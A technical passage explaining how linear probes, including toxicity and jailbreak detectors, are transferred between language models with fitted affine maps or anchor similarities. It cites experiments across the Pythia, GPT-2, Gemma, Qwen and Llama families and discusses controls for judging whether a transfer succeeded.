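The transferred probe is therefore an ordinary linear probe on B, with weights Pᵀw and constant w·p + b.

For example, let A have width two and B width three, with

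$$w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b = 0.5, \quad P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad p = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Then Pᵀw = (1, −2, 4), and the new constant is 0.5 − 2 + 0.5 = −1. If B's activation is (2, 1, 0.5), the transferred probe scores it 2 − 2 + 2 − 1 = 1. Mapping the activation first gives (3.5, 1.5), which A's probe scores 3.5 − 3 + 0.5 = 1, the same result.

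To move a probe from A to B, the map has to run the other way, from B to A. An easy mistake is to fit a map from A to B and apply it to w as if w were an activation. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* measured the effect of this mistake on probes transferred to Gemma 3 12B. Probes transferred with the correct formula reached 86% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes, compared with −10% to 17% for the mistaken one. The two methods agree if the map is a pure rotation.

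Fitting P takes a lot of text because P has many entries (512 × 768 = 393,216 between Pythia 70M and 160M, for example), but it takes no labels. If the two models share a tokenizer, every token provides a pair of activations. If their tokenizers differ, the tokens don't line up, but researchers can still compare the activations at the end of each text.

Theory gives some reason to expect an affine map to work. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* proves that if two models of the same width give identical output scores on every input, an invertible affine map relates their final-layer activations, under some technical conditions. Real models give different outputs, and the theorem doesn't cover the middle layers, where probes often work best, so whether a map works there has to be tested.

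### From a small model to a larger one

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps between the activations of Pythia 70M and 160M, GPT-2 124M and 355M, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each pair, they chose a layer in the smaller model and the layer in the larger model whose activations had the strongest linear relationship to those of the first. They trained the maps in both directions together on 180,000 samples of OpenWebText, penalising prediction errors and any failure of the two maps to undo each other.

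The maps were checked by starting a text in one model and finishing it in the other. Going from the smaller GPT-2 model to the larger one gave a next-token loss of 3.08, almost the same as the smaller model's own 3.07. With Pythia, the loss was 3.99, worse than the smaller model's 3.60, so the Pythia map lost more information.

Chen and colleagues transferred sparse probes between models in the Pythia and GPT-2 pairs. These probes use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each probe uses the 1 to 50 features whose average activity differs most between the two classes. To use a probe on the larger model, they mapped that model's activations to the smaller model and computed the same features there.

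Without refitting, the transferred probes did better than probes on random features on most of the eight datasets. The exceptions were the datasets on code and on identifying languages, where refitting the probes on the same transferred features brought accuracy close to that of probes on the larger model's own features. Averaged over the datasets, an ordinary linear probe transferred from Pythia 70M to the 160M model without refitting was about as accurate as a probe trained on the 160M model.

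Chen and colleagues don't explain the two failures. Since refitting fixed them, the transferred features must still have distinguished the classes, and only the old weights or thresholds were wrong. The likely cause is that the maps were fitted on OpenWebText, which is mostly English prose and has little code or foreign text. If the maps misplaced all such text by a similar amount, every score would shift and accuracy would drop, but refitting the probe could correct for it.

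Their experiments on steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations along a chosen direction, support this explanation. A German direction transferred from Gemma 2 2B to the 9B model produced German answers 83% of the time, compared with 85% for the 9B model's own direction. For Greek, the figures were 4% and 87%. In general, languages more common in OpenWebText transferred better. Fitting the maps on text with more code and more languages would test the explanation directly.

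The paper also reports a 30% to 50% saving in compute from starting the larger Pythia model's autoencoder with the transferred weights, but this applies to training sparse autoencoders, not probes. The figure excludes the compute used to train the smaller model's autoencoder, about 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, compared with 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for training the larger one from scratch. The method therefore saves compute only for someone who already has the smaller autoencoder or needs both. Fitting a linear probe takes so little compute that transferring one mainly saves labeled data.

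### From one family to another

A small test in 2026 compared six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families. It measured the similarity between their layers using a version of CKA corrected for inflated scores in wide models. The most similar layers scored 0.18 to 0.22 for models from different families, compared with 0.91 for Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. Randomly shuffling the texts 500 times always gave a lower similarity between families, so the real similarity was weak but not due to chance.

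This weak similarity was not enough for reliable probe transfer. With a map fitted on 10,000 general texts, a probe that recognised sports news was 97% accurate when transferred between the two Llama models, compared with 98.6% for the target model's own probe. Between Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, the sports probe was 71% accurate, and a sentiment probe was near chance. This was the only cross-family pair tested for probe transfer, so the result may not hold for others.

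Transfer worked better between the larger models in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, which used 12,800 neutral texts to build maps between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For all six source-target pairs, transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. The tasks and layers differed from those in the small test, so model size may not explain the improvement.

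Keeping 85% of the above-chance AUROC can also mean a large increase in error. If the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.96, the transferred one has 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.46 ≈ 0.89, so probe error (1 − AUROC) rises from 0.04 to 0.11. Still, the probes transferred this well even though the maps explained only 13% to 47% of the variance in activations on the truthfulness and sentiment texts. A probe uses only one direction, so it can work even when the map loses most of the other information.

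*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* transferred five probes from the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B without using any labels from the target models. These are the AUROCs:

| Property | Qwen2.5 7B (source) | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 14B | Mistral 7B | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.955 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.926 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
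| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.857 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

For toxicity and sentiment, the transferred probes matched or beat new probes trained on the target model with 500 labels. The jailbreak probe transferred well within the Qwen family but much worse to Mistral, so good transfer for one property doesn't guarantee it for another.

### Larger gaps in size

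The largest gap in size comes from a method that doesn't fit a map. Bakker and Louizos describe each example by how similar it is to a fixed set of other examples, called anchors. They join the activations from all layers into one long vector h, do the same for each anchor to get aᵢ, and compute the angle between them:

$$r_i = \arccos\!\left(\frac{h \cdot a_i}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert a_i \rVert}\right)$$

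With 300 anchors, every model gives 300 numbers per example, whatever its width or depth. A probe trained on these numbers can therefore run on any model that has processed the same anchors. Rotating a model's activations doesn't change the angles between them.

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.948 when used on a Llama model with 70 billion. A probe trained on the larger model itself had 0.960. The larger model's probe was near chance on the smaller model, but even the smaller model's own probe reached only 0.682.

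These results may reflect the models' answers more than a shared representation of truth. In their multiple-choice tests, Bakker and Louizos read the activations just before the model answers. A probe that only detected which option the model was about to choose would therefore do better on models that choose correctly more often. Their probes for the correct answer did transfer better to models that answered more accurately. Controlling for the chosen option would show how much else the probes detect.

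Transferring a probe can also fail when the target model is capable. Probes that predicted whether a maths solution would be correct had an AUROC of only 0.524 when transferred to OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Probes trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.785.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The GPT-OSS result illustrates why it matters what a transfer test is meant to establish. If the aim is only to show that the same property can be read in both models, a separate probe for each is enough, fitted and tested on that model's activations with the usual controls for confounds. By this standard, GPT-OSS has a readable signal about whether its solutions are correct, even though the transferred probes failed.

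A stronger claim is that the same direction represents the property in both models after mapping. To test it, a researcher keeps model A's probe fixed, fits the map without labels, and compares the transferred probe with model B's own probe on new examples. The transferred probe may fail because the map is poor, which is probably what happened for code and languages in Chen and colleagues' experiments. If the map has learned the task, the probe may succeed even if the models don't share the direction.

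This is a risk in *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026), which fitted linear maps with the help of task labels and found that classifiers mostly kept their accuracy. Suppose u is the best weight vector for a probe on B. The map could simply be

$$P = \frac{w u^\top}{\lVert w \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad P^\top w = u$$

Fitting the map this way works for any nonzero w, even a random one, so good accuracy doesn't necessarily depend on what A's probe learned. One control is to replace w with random weights and fit the map again. If accuracy is just as high, the map has learned the task.

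Fitting the map on neutral, unlabelled text avoids most of this problem, but the map might still build A's signal out of simple word clues in B's activations. The untrained model in the table above controls for this. Its AUROC is close to 0.5 for jailbreaks, sentiment and moderation, so the map alone can't explain those transfers. For harmful content its AUROC is 0.632, and its margin above 0.5 is almost half of the source probe's.

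The third claim, that the same labels are enough to refit a probe, can hold even if the models share no directions. It can be tested by fitting a new probe on B with the labelled texts already used for A. Reusing the labels makes sense for a property of the text, such as toxicity, because they are the same for every model. If the label is whether the model's own answer was correct, B needs new labels even for the same questions. Within a model family, Wu and Wei's scaling laws can help predict the refitted probe's error.

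Refitting a probe is usually better than copying it if the old labels still apply. Tsatsos refitted probes on all eight successor models with the same 450 prompts, and each refitted probe had an AUROC 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the copied one.
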